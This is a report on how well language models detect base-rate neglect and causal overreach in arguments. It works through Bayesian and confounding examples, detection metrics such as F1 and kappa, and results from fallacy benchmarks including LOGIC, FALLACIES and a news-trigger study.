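# Can Language Models Detect Base-Rate Neglect and Causal Overreach in Human Arguments?

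## The two errors and how their detection is measured

Base-rate neglect and causal overreach are common errors in written arguments. A writer commits base-rate neglect by drawing a conclusion about a case without accounting for a base rate that would change it. The base rate is how common something is in the relevant group, before considering evidence about the particular case. Causal overreach is making a causal claim that is stronger than the evidence given supports. Both errors appear in medical advice, news stories and policy memos. Both are informal fallacies, which are errors in an argument's content rather than its logical form.

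Psychologists have studied how people handle base rates since the 1970s. A newer question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can detect a missing base rate or a causal claim that goes beyond its evidence. This matters because people can now ask a model what is wrong with a draft. Detection can mean several things, and some arguments that seem to contain these errors are sound.

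### Base-rate neglect

In an invented example, an insurer's tool flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones as suspicious, and 1% of all claims are fraudulent. A writer who has read about the tool's performance concludes that a flagged claim is almost certainly fraud.

The base rate here is the 1%. Bayes' rule, the theorem that combines a base rate with new evidence, gives the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent. The upright bar reads "given":

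P(fraud | flag) = P(fraud) × P(flag | fraud) / [P(fraud) × P(flag | fraud) + P(honest) × P(flag | honest)]

= 0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

So the true figure is about 15%, a long way from almost certain.

The same calculation is easier with counts. Of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims. So 90 of the 585 flagged claims are fraudulent, which is again about 15%. The tool wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, but there are so many honest claims that these false alarms outnumber the frauds it catches by more than five to one.

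In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer describes doing this calculation while driving to an HIV test. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test detected 99% of infections but gave a false positive for 0.5% of uninfected men. Out of 10,000 men, about 2 infected men and 50 uninfected men would test positive, so a positive result meant roughly a 4% chance of infection. Gigerenzer argues that percentages and counts are mathematically equivalent, but people find counts easier to reason with. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of answers were correct when such problems were given as probabilities and about 24% when they were given as counts, so most answers were wrong even with counts.

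A closely related mistake is to confuse the two directions of a conditional probability, such as by reading "90% of fraudulent claims get flagged" as "90% of flagged claims are fraudulent". Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, call this the inverse fallacy and treat it as intertwined with base-rate neglect, which they define as underweighting or ignoring how common a disease is. The insurance writer may have made either mistake or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone. Medical training gives little protection against these mistakes. Hefter and colleagues gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and on every problem at least 65% of the answers were wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that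 combined correctness with confidence.

Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, proposed that people leave out a base rate they have because they rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item dominate. A flag on a particular claim seems more relevant to that claim than the share of fraud among all claims, so people judge by the flag.

How much the omission matters depends on the base rate. Hefter and colleagues repeat an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid Covid test that detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. When 5 in 10,000 people are infected, only 2% of positive results are correct. When 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, 81.6% are correct.

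### Causal overreach

Suppose a city offers free job coaching to unemployed residents. Six months later, 60% of those who enrolled have jobs, compared with 40% of those who did not. A columnist writes that coaching raises employment by 20 percentage points and that the city should therefore make it compulsory.

The figures support a weaker statement, that people who enrolled found work more often. Collections of fallacies usually include the step from this statement to the stronger one under "false cause", a label that covers several different faults.

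The most familiar is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Suppose that, with or without coaching, 70% of unemployed graduates and 30% of unemployed non-graduates find work within six months. Suppose also that graduates make up three quarters of the people who enrol and one quarter of those who do not. Then the employment rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% among the enrolled and 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% among the rest. The difference in graduate share produces the columnist's whole gap, even though the coaching has no effect.

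In reverse causation, the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Some employers might promise applicants a job if they take the course first, so the job offer would cause the enrolment. Selection concerns how people get into the data. If discouraged participants drop out and the city counts only those who finish, the 60% describes the people who stayed, who may have had better prospects all along.

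The columnist might also have had no comparison group and pointed out only that unemployment fell after the scheme began. Inferring a cause from sequence alone is called *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). A seasonal rise in hiring would explain the fall just as well.

Coaching may still work. A claim overreaches when it goes further than its evidence supports, but it can still be true. It can also overreach only in part, since coaching might help by 5 points instead of 20, or might help volunteers but not people whom the city requires to attend.

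### What the wording gives away

The columnist's overreach is visible in the verb "raises", which asserts a cause, whereas "found work more often" reports a difference. A careful reader can notice this by comparing the verb with the figures. No word in the insurance argument reveals its error in this way. The full argument might be that the tool catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones, so a flagged claim is almost certainly fraud. Both figures are correct. The conclusion would also be correct at an insurer where 51% of claims were fraudulent, since a flagged claim would then have about a 95% chance of being fraud. It is wrong here because of the actual share of claims that are fraudulent, which the argument omits and a reader has to think to ask for.

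Causal wording is a better clue than that, but much less reliable than it looks. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 articles from 18 leading health journals. None reported a randomised trial, and most were observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. "Cause" was the main linking word in only 9 of the articles, while forms of "associate" were the main linking word in 45.7% of abstracts. Yet 26 of 47 reviewers thought that even "associate" carries some causal implication. A writer can also avoid every causal verb and still give advice that makes sense only if the relationship is causal. Among abstracts that recommended an action, 44.5% implied causation more strongly in the recommendation than in the main finding.

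Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, found the same pattern in diabetes guidelines. Of 114 causal statements, 31 (27.2%) were stronger than any of the studies they cited. Of 83 recommendations, 29 depended on a stronger causal claim than the surrounding statements made. One recommendation suggests screening for and treating risk factors on the ground that pre-diabetes is associated with higher cardiovascular risk. The only linking word is "associated", but Wang and colleagues rated the advice as strongly dependent on causation.

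The phrase "risk factor" can hide a causal claim in a similar way. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reviewed 66 articles and found that 59 used the term. Some of their authors treated risk factors as targets for intervention, which assumes that changing the factor would change the outcome.

Word choice also varies with the author. In *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, Wang and Yu (2026) analysed more than 90,000 abstracts and found causal language more common among less experienced authors and smaller teams, among other groups. A model that relies on causal verbs will therefore flag some authors for their style and miss others who make the same inference in more cautious language.

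### When there is no error to find

Omitting a base rate is an error only if including it would change the conclusion. If the insurance writer had concluded that flagged claims deserve a second look, leaving out the 1% base rate would not have been an error. A flag raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 15%, which is a decent reason to look again.

A harder case arises when people disagree about which base rate to use. The 1% covers all claims, but the fraud rate might be 4% among claims from new customers and 0.5% among claims for water damage, and the claim being assessed might belong to both groups. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines this reference-class problem, for a single individual, as belonging to two groups that give different probabilities when neither group contains the other. Its example is Alfred, who is at a rodeo where 99%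 of the crowd did not pay. Among former Boy Scouts in the crowd the figure is 10%, and among Canadians it is 33%. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so no data exist for the group that fits him best. Narrowing the group does not help in general, because a group of people identical to Alfred in every respect contains only Alfred.

Philosophers once regarded this as a difficulty for the frequentist theory of probability, which identifies probabilities with frequencies in a group. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival theories also have versions of it. The difficulty arises in practice as well, as when Gigerenzer, on his way to his HIV test, wondered which of the groups he belonged to he should use for his base rate.

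In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) criticized the whole idea of a base-rate fallacy. He argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that few real tasks fit the narrow Bayesian framework well enough to say who has made a mistake. He objected to using Bayes' theorem mechanically to find errors without checking its assumptions or asking what the decision maker was trying to do. He also pointed out that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, and sometimes redundant because the other evidence already carries the same information.

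In the lawyer–engineer problem, the field's most famous test, participants learn that a group contains, for example, 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They then read a description of one member that sounds like an engineer and estimate the probability that he is one. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023) points out that this problem has no single Bayesian answer, because it doesn't specify what proportion of each profession fits the description. If a participant estimates that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers fit, and the group has 10 engineers and 90 lawyers, the probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%. Without such estimates, a researcher cannot fully support the claim that a participant ignored the base rate.

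Not all of Koehler's commentators agreed with him. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) called his critique persuasive but perhaps overstated, and argued that the Bayesian standard is still useful. *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996) suggested that people who seem to neglect a base rate may often be thinking of a different reference class than the experimenter is. In his response, Koehler reported agreement that simple conclusions about a general base-rate fallacy are inappropriate, and that it is more useful to study when people give base rates more or less weight.

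That seems right, and the insurance example still holds, because the base rate there is known, relevant and large in its effect. But a good critic who notices that an argument omits a base rate also needs some reason to think that a suitable one exists and would matter.

Likewise, a causal claim is not an error when the study design supports it, as it would if people were randomly assigned to coaching. Some journals allow causal wording only for randomised trials. Haber and colleagues describe the belief behind such rules, that only these trials can support a causal inference, as common but inaccurate. A model that objects to every causal verb in an observational study is applying a style rule rather than checking whether the design supports the claim. A conclusion that is stronger than each of its sources is not always an overreach either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several weaker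 pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger claim, which their sentence-by-sentence ratings could not capture.

### Four tasks that look like one

"The model detected the error" can describe at least four different achievements. Given the insurance argument, a model might do any of the following:

- say that the argument is flawed;
- name the flaw as base-rate neglect;
- mark the passage that carries it, known as the span;
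- state what is missing, namely the share of all claims that are fraudulent.

Studies often merge these tasks, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A model can call the argument flawed because the tool might be biased against some customers, which is a fair concern but unrelated to the error. It can also label the argument "base-rate neglect" because it resembles textbook examples, without being able to say which rate is missing. Marking the passage is difficult when the error is an omission, since an annotator could reasonably mark "almost certainly fraud", the 90% figure, or the whole sentence. Causal overreach is easier to mark because there is usually a verb that expresses the causal claim.

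For someone revising a draft, stating the missing information is the most useful of the four. A model might note that a base rate is missing, identify which one, supply a plausible value, or work out how the conclusion changes. One reason to keep these apart is that Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that the best models of that time did well on problems that supplied every number Bayes' rule requires, but were much worse at recalling a base rate themselves. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o put the share of graduate students in one small field at 2% to 4%, but it used figures between 10% and 30% in the middle of a longer judgement about one person. Later models may recall base rates better, but recalling a number and calculating with it are still different tasks.

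### Measuring detection

Suppose experts have sorted 200 arguments into 40 flawed and 160 sound ones, and a model reads them all and flags those it considers flawed. The counts, again invented, are these:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of flawed arguments that the model flags (30 of 40, or 75%). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that it flags (20 of 160, or 12.5%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (30 of 50, or 60%).

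In medicine, the detection rate is called sensitivity and precision is called positive predictive value, which many of the physicians in Hefter and colleagues' study got wrong. The insurance tool has a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a precision of 15%. Precision depends on how common flawed arguments are in a collection of texts as well as on the model, so a figure from one collection may not hold for another.

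F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

F1 can be misleading because it ignores the 140 sound arguments that the model correctly left unflagged. In a different collection where half the arguments are flawed, a model that flags every argument has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%. Its F1 is also 0.67, even though it has not distinguished flawed arguments from sound ones. An F1 score means little without the share of flawed arguments in the test or, better, the false-alarm rate. A study that uses many fallacy labels may compute F1 for each and report the average, which can hide a poor score on the label of interest.

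Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The model in the table agrees with the experts on 30 + 140 = 170 of the 200 arguments, or 85%. But it flags 25% of the arguments, and the experts call 20% flawed, so if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated they would still agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

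kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model that flags everything and a model that flags nothing both score 0, even though the one that flags nothing would agree with the experts on 80% of these 200 arguments.

Researchers also use kappa and related statistics to check whether human experts agree with each other, and for causal language the agreement can be low. Haber and colleagues trained their reviewers, gave them written guidance and had them discuss difficult cases. When two reviewers independently rated how strongly an abstract's main sentence implied causation, on a four-point scale, they gave the same rating 35.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can account for how far apart two ratings are, was 0.29. If a model's judgment differs from one such reviewer's,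 the model may be wrong, or its judgment may match another reviewer's.

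## Short arguments and news articles labelled by experts

Researchers most often test whether a model can find faults in arguments by comparing its answers with labels that people have already assigned, so the results are only as reliable as the labels. They call a collection of labelled texts with a scoring rule a benchmark. Most fallacy benchmarks have a label for some form of causal overreach, but very few have one for base-rate neglect, and none of the main ones includes a separate score for it.

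### How a fallacy benchmark is built

The builders first choose the texts, which might be one-line examples from teaching materials, forum posts, news articles or sentences written for the test. The difficulty of the test depends largely on this choice. A textbook example is written to illustrate a single error, so the error is usually obvious and the text contains little else. A news article may contain several errors or none, and any errors are surrounded by ordinary reporting.

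The builders then choose and define the labels. If no label covers a missing base rate, an annotator who notices one cannot record it, and a model that points it out gets no credit.

Next, two or more people label the same texts independently. The builders measure how well these annotators agree, and then someone settles the disagreements to produce the final labels, called the gold standard. Agreement between annotators roughly limits how well a model can score, because a model cannot reliably match labels that trained people dispute.

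Small differences in the scoring rule can change what a score means. If every text in the collection is flawed, the model only has to name the flaw, and nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. If the model has to mark a span, the builders must decide how much overlap with the annotators' span is enough. Some require an exact match, so a model fails if it includes one extra word.

### One label per argument

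In 2022, Jin and colleagues published LOGIC, an early and much-reused collection of 2,449 short examples from educational material. The examples are sorted into 13 types of fallacy, including false causality, another name for false cause. They also trained a classifier that took each argument's structure into account. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) give its accuracy as 48% in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*.

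Studies that use LOGIC normally accept one label per example, but a bad argument often has more than one flaw. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that right and wrong must be objective, since otherwise torturing babies for fun could be right. The gold label is appeal to emotion. Llama-3.3-70b, an open model from Meta, labelled it a false dilemma because the argument offers only two options and ignores other moral theories. That criticism is reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

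MAFALDA (Helwe et al., 2024) deals with this problem by letting annotators record several acceptable labels for the same passage. A model gets credit for giving any of them. MAFALDA's 23 labels include false causality and causal oversimplification (treating one cause among many as the only one).

### The collection that includes the base-rate fallacy

Every example in LOGIC is fallacious, so it cannot be used to test whether a model wrongly labels sound arguments as fallacious. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALLACIES, a collection that pairs flawed arguments with sound ones. FALLACIES is also the only major collection with a label for base-rate neglect.

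The researchers took the names and definitions of 232 fallacies from reference works. For each fallacy, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the definition and a random noun, and asked it to write a flawed step of reasoning involving that noun, in the form "since A and B, therefore C". Ten trained graduate students corrected these drafts, then made a sound version of each flawed step with as few changes as possible. This produced ten flawed and ten sound steps for each fallacy, or 4,640 steps in all. When three more experts relabelled a sample of 50, their average agreement with the labels was very high, at a kappa of 0.856, though people agree more easily about short artificial steps with one error each than about real prose.

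The models had two tasks. In the first, they answered yes or no to whether a step was correct, so guessing would score 50%. In the second, they saw only flawed steps and had to pick the right fallacy name from all 232, so guessing would score 0.4%. The table shows accuracy for the two OpenAI models. The overall figure is the average of the scores for formal fallacies (errors of logical form) and informal ones.

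| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging steps correct or incorrect, overall | 87.7% | 81.0% |
| Same task, "insufficiency" fallacies only | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| Naming the fallacy, overall | 35.0% | 17.3% |
| Same task, "insufficiency" fallacies only | 27.2% | 16.4% |

The relevant row is "Insufficiency", which covers arguments whose evidence is too weak for the conclusion, because Hong and colleagues put both the base-rate fallacy and "questionable cause" there. They define the base-rate fallacy as ignoring statistical information in favour of irrelevant information that seems relevant, and questionable cause as concluding that one thing caused another simply because the two regularly occur together. The score of 92.1% looks reassuring for both fallacies.

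GPT-4's accuracy of 92.1% on the insufficiency group is very little evidence of how well it judges base-rate reasoning, though. The group contains 58 fallacies with 20 steps each, and only one of them is the base-rate fallacy. GPT-4 misjudged about 92 of the 1,160 steps, which could include all 20 base-rate steps or none of them. Hong and colleagues don't publish scores for individual fallacies.

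The design is also a problem for this report's purposes. The builders wanted each step to contain all the information needed to judge it, so a base-rate step should state the base rate and then ignore it. The insurance writer, for example, would have mentioned that 1% of claims are fraudulent and still concluded that a flagged claim is almost certainly fraud. This is a real form of base-rate neglect, but writers who commit the error usually leave the figure out, and a model that can spot an ignored base rate may not notice when one is missing.

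For causal overreach, Hong and colleagues print one pair of reasoning steps, one flawed and one sound, with GPT-4's answers. The flawed step says that grebos (followers of a British rock subculture) are often seen during rainstorms and that rainstorms cause floods, so grebos cause floods. GPT-4 correctly rejected it. The sound step concludes only that grebos can be seen during floods, and GPT-4 rejected that as well. One pair is not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, and a strict reader might side with GPT-4, since the grebos could go home before the flooding starts. But the pair does show why sound steps are needed, because a model that rejects every step with a causal verb in it would get the flawed step right without detecting the fallacy.

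The gap between the judging and naming scores is large, but the naming score probably understates the models' ability. The list has separate entries for "oversimplified cause", "causal reductionism" and "insignificant cause", all of which describe giving one factor too much credit. It also has "misleading vividness", which means letting a few dramatic events outweigh much statistical evidence, and many cases of base-rate neglect would fit. A model that picks a closely related label has still identified most of the problem. The judging score overstates ability, since a model can answer "no" for a bad reason and still get the point.

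Hong and colleagues gave models the name and definition of the relevant fallacy before asking whether a step was correct, much as someone might tell a model which error to look for in a draft. GPT-4's overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and its accuracy on informal fallacies fell by 2.3 points. Most other models got worse, and Llama2-70B fell by 25.3 points to 55.4%, which is close to guessing. Hong and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may have interfered with the models' decisions. Another possibility is that naming a fallacy makes a model see it in the step's sound counterpart too, but they do not report false alarms separately, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

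These experiments date from late 2023, and models have improved enormously since then. The scores are history, while the missing breakdown is still missing.

### Adding context to the prompt

Jeong and colleagues tried to improve the naming of fallacies by making the model think about the argument first. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of it and a statement of its goal.
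2. The model turns each of these into a question about the text, such as whether a personal attack distracts from the issue.
3. The model names the fallacy three times, once with the help of each question, and the researchers record how confident it is each time.
4. The model sees all three questions, ranked by confidence, and gives a final answer.

They tested the method on LOGIC and four other collections. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with a plain prompt and with the full method.

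| Collection | Texts | Labels | Plain prompt | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 2,449 | 13 | 40% | 49% |
| Propaganda in news | 12,267 | 16 | 32% | 40% |
| Argotario (dialogues from a game) | 1,338 | 6 | 60% | 84% |
| Covid-19 | 154 | 11 | 36% | 86% |
| Climate news | 685 | 11 | 18% | 78% |

The large gains in the last two rows deserve some suspicion. Every accuracy that Jeong and colleagues report for a single run on the Covid collection is a multiple of one fourteenth, rounded to two places, which suggests that the test set contained only 14 texts. On the climate collection, GPT-4 scored 72% when it saw the three questions with no ranking, but only 31% when it saw them with a random ranking. If the questions were helping the model understand the argument, a random ranking should not have cut its accuracy by more than half.

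The gain on LOGIC is smaller and easier to believe. On LOGIC, GPT-4 still did far worse than RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, which reached 80% after Jeong and colleagues trained it on LOGIC's own examples and added the explanation questions. RoBERTa probably did better because part of the task is learning how a particular collection uses its labels, which a model cannot work out from the names alone. It is unlikely that RoBERTa is better than GPT-4 at evaluating arguments.

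To compare the collections, Jeong and colleagues merged false cause, false causality, *post hoc* and causal oversimplification into one class. A score for this class therefore doesn't show whether a model can recognise an overstated cause or catches only crude *post hoc* arguments. Some of the gold labels are also doubtful. One text says that there is no trend in global droughts, and that both cold snaps and heatwaves are down in the United States. Its gold label is false causality. GPT-4 gave that answer with the plain prompt, but after each of the three questions it answered "cherry picking", which counted as a mistake. The text makes no causal claim, so "cherry picking" seems a better answer than the gold label.

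More recently, Ajjour and colleagues tested models on LOGIC as part of a benchmark of 46 tasks from 33 collections. Llama-3.3-70b reached an F1 of 0.48, averaged over the 13 types, and 0.51 after seeing four examples. Qwen3-32b, an open model from Alibaba, reached 0.40 without examples and 0.43 with four. When prompted to think step by step, Llama dropped to 0.30 and Qwen to 0.21.

The drop in fallacy recognition when the models use reasoning is partly a result of the test's settings. Across the five tasks that Ajjour and colleagues group under argument reasoning, Qwen reached its text limit before answering in 78% of cases, and they assigned those cases random labels. Llama sometimes ignored the required answer format. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the strongest model in their comparison, but the available figure of 0.56 is an average over all five tasks, one of which is choosing the unstated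 assumption that connects a reason to a claim.

One of the five tasks is closer to what an editor does. The models read passages from US presidential debates, split them into spans and labelled any span that contained one of seven fallacies. The three open models that Ajjour and colleagues analyse in detail never exceeded an F1 of 0.13. The scoring required an exact match with the annotators' span, so the low scores reflect both missed fallacies and disagreements about where a fallacy begins and ends.

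### Nine triggers in fifty news articles

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested newer models on longer and more natural texts, and scored naming and locating separately. It studied "cognitive bias triggers", which differ slightly from fallacies and are features of a text that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts.

Their list has nine triggers. Illusory truth is repeating a claim until it feels true, and negativity bias is giving bad news more weight than the facts support. The bandwagon effect is using popularity in place of evidence, and authority bias is using credentials in the same way. Declinism is comparing the present with an idealised past, and hindsight bias is presenting an outcome as obvious all along. The identifiable victim effect is using one person's story to provoke a reaction that the overall figures might not justify. The remaining two are stereotyping and illusory correlation.

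Illusory correlation matters most here because it is close to causal overreach. The annotators' handbook defines it as presenting two things as linked, causally or otherwise, when the evidence is coincidental, selective or too weak. In the handbook's example, crime rises by 5% the day after a new mayor takes office, and the writer blames the mayor's policies. The acceptable version reports the same rise and adds that monthly changes of this size are normal.

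Fettach and De Bie drew 50 English articles at random from an existing collection of news about Covid-19, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine. The articles averaged about 750 words. Two annotators, one with a degree in psychology and one studying linguistics, trained on practice rounds and then labelled every article independently. For each trigger they marked the shortest passage whose removal would eliminate it. Fettach then reviewed the labels and settled the disagreements.

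The annotators agreed moderately on which triggers an article contained, with an average kappa of 0.53. Kappa can be low for rare labels even when annotators usually agree. The annotators gave the same verdict on the bandwagon effect for 45 of the 50 articles, but one marked it in only three articles and the other in four, so they would have agreed on 87% by chance. The resulting kappa was (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23. For illusory correlation, kappa was 0.60, one of the higher values.

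Six models from 2026 (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4) then did the same task. They received a one-line definition of each trigger and zero, three or ten annotated articles as examples. A model located a trigger correctly if the text it marked overlapped enough with the text the annotators had marked for the same trigger. The table gives the range across the six models, and its last column shows the score for one annotator's labels measured against the other's.

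| | No examples | Ten examples | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the triggers in an article (F1) | 0.45–0.62 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.745 |
| Articles with exactly the right set of triggers | 0–7% | 5–13% | 36% |
| Locating the triggers (F1) | 0.06–0.15 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models approach human agreement in naming triggers but fall far short of it in locating them. The second claim is well supported, since the best model's score for locating triggers is less than half the score of one annotator measured against the other.

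The first half is less certain, because a model can get a high F1 partly by knowing which labels are common. Illusory truth occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. A program that flagged it in every article without reading any of them would have a precision of 90% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F1 of 0.95. The six models averaged 0.89. Guessing common labels also works for the overall score. The gold standard contains 148 article-trigger pairs. A program that always named the four most common triggers would make 200 guesses and get 103 right, so its F1 would be 2 × 103 / (200 + 148) ≈ 0.59. The models scored only slightly higher, at 0.64 to 0.69, and ten annotated examples are enough to give a model some idea of which triggers are common.

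Fettach and De Bie also report results that exclude illusory truth. With ten examples, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 at naming the other eight triggers, compared with 0.64 between annotators. A fixed list could score at most 0.48, so the models do seem to be using information from the articles. They scored only 0.12 to 0.16 at locating these triggers, compared with 0.44 between annotators.

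The models' average F1 for locating illusory correlation was 0.18, which is low but among the best of the nine triggers. The annotators had found 39 instances in 16 articles, and the models mostly failed to mark the same passages. The two annotators' marked words overlapped with an F1 of 0.50 for this trigger, but that measure is more forgiving, so the two scores don't give the exact size of the gap between the models and the annotators.

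The models did better at naming than at locating. For illusory correlation, the F1 for naming was between 2.1 and 4.0 times the F1 for locating, or roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Flagging all 50 articles would give an F1 of 2 × 16 / (50 + 16) ≈ 0.48. The models were therefore either clearly useful at noticing unsupported causal links or no better than flagging every article, depending on where in that range the true figure lies.

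The models' answers also varied from run to run. Fettach and De Bie gave each model the same prompt, without examples, three times. Depending on the model, all three runs returned identical triggers for between one and nine of the 50 articles. The averages barely changed, but a writer who checks a draft once might get a different answer by asking again.

### Surface cues

When the models were wrong, they tended to over-report triggers that have an obvious cue in the wording. With ten examples, the average model reported negativity bias in 39 of the 50 articles, although the gold standard has it in only 23. For authority bias the two counts were 30 and 19, and for declinism they were 10.5 and 6. The annotators' handbook warns that the cue alone is not enough. Quoting an expert, for example, is normal journalism and becomes authority bias only when the credential replaces the evidence.

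Fettach and De Bie therefore checked which passages the models had marked for these three triggers. Only 9.2% of them matched a gold passage for the same trigger, compared with 26.9% for the other six triggers. Another 60.8% were in text that no annotator had marked at all. The researchers searched this last group for simple cues and compared it with random stretches of text of the same length.

| Trigger | Cue | Passages only the models marked | Random passages |
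|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | A negative word | 59% | 20% |
| Authority bias | A word such as "expert" or "study" | 59% | 26% |
| Declinism | A reference to the past | 35% | 11% |

In one article with no triggers, all six models marked authority bias in a sentence that attributed a fact to a public health agency and negativity bias in a plain report of a death toll.

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to what a trigger looks like rather than to what makes it manipulative. The support for this comes from passages the models marked that had the cue but in which the annotators, who knew the conditions, saw no trigger. The high rate of cues would not be enough on its own, because a perfect detector of authority bias would also mark passages full of references to experts and studies.

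Two other explanations could account for some of the excess. The models had only one-line definitions, and the one for declinism leaves out the requirement that the writer omit the past's problems. The right threshold is also uncertain. Of the two trained annotators, who had the full handbook, one marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. But the models marked it in 39, and their definition of authority bias did say that the reliance on authority must go beyond what the evidence supports. The cue explanation probably accounts for much of the over-flagging, though a test with the full handbook would be more convincing.

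The cue test did not include illusory correlation. An equivalent test would check whether models mark passages because they contain "after", "led to" or "because", regardless of the evidence in the article. It is unknown whether the models do this. Haber and colleagues' work on health journals suggests that it would be a poor strategy, since authors can imply causation without any such word. Recognisable wording also did not always lead the models to over-report a bias. They reported hindsight bias too rarely, in 7.5 articles against 11, even though it has stock phrases such as "it was always clear that".

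Fettach and De Bie tested these models in a fairly unfavourable setup. They did not switch on any reasoning mode, which might have helped with conditions that depend on the rest of the article. They also scored GPT-5.6's unusable answers, about a tenth of its total, as if the model had found nothing. The sample is small enough that most differences between models on a single trigger could be noise.

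The gold standard is also not the only defensible one. The same articles already had expert labels for persuasion techniques, and Fettach and De Bie compared the two sets on 32 articles. Illusory correlation has a close counterpart among the techniques, but the kappa between the two labels was at most 0.24. A model that looks for unsupported causal links could therefore score well against one set of expert labels and badly against the other.

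### Which label lists include base-rate neglect

Some developers build these lists into tools. *Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that underlines possible fallacies in news articles and explains them to the reader. The extension gives a language model definitions and examples of nine fallacies and prompts it to find the sentences where they occur. The table compares its list with those of the benchmarks.

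| List | Labels for fallacies or triggers | Causal overreach | Base-rate neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 13 | False causality | None |
| MAFALDA | 23 | False causality, causal oversimplification | None |
| FALLACIES (Hong and colleagues) | 232 | Questionable cause and several related labels | Base-rate fallacy: 20 steps, no separate score |
| Argotario | 5 | None | None |
| News triggers (Fettach and De Bie) | 9 | Illusory correlation | None |
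| News extension (Fan and colleagues) | 9 | *Post hoc*, false cause | None |

The column is empty partly because many of these lists focus on persuasion and misinformation, where personal attacks and emotional appeals are more familiar. Fan and colleagues, for example, chose fallacies that are common in online news and often mislead readers. There is also a practical reason. Fettach and De Bie included a trigger only if it produced a signal in the text that annotators could mark, and an omitted base rate, like the one in the insurance argument, doesn't produce one.

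A missing base rate is also hard to judge from the text alone. Fan and colleagues note for each fallacy whether a reader can identify it from the article or needs outside information, and they say both *post hoc* and false cause need outside information. A missing base rate needs it even more clearly, because the critic has to know or look up roughly how common the thing is before deciding whether the omission matters. An annotator with a handbook but no time for research would struggle to label it consistently.

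A high score on LOGIC would be some evidence that a model can recognise crude causal errors. Neither a high nor a low score would show whether it can detect base-rate neglect, because no example has that label. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot isn't restricted to a fixed list of labels, so it may well point out a missing base rate when a user asks what is wrong with an argument. Benchmarks of this kind don't measure whether it does.

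A classifier with LOGIC's 13 labels has no correct label for the insurance argument. The nearest is probably faulty generalisation, which would suggest that the writer had looked at too few cases. The writer might then collect thousands more test results, find that the fraud-detection tool still catches 90% of fraudulent claims, and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

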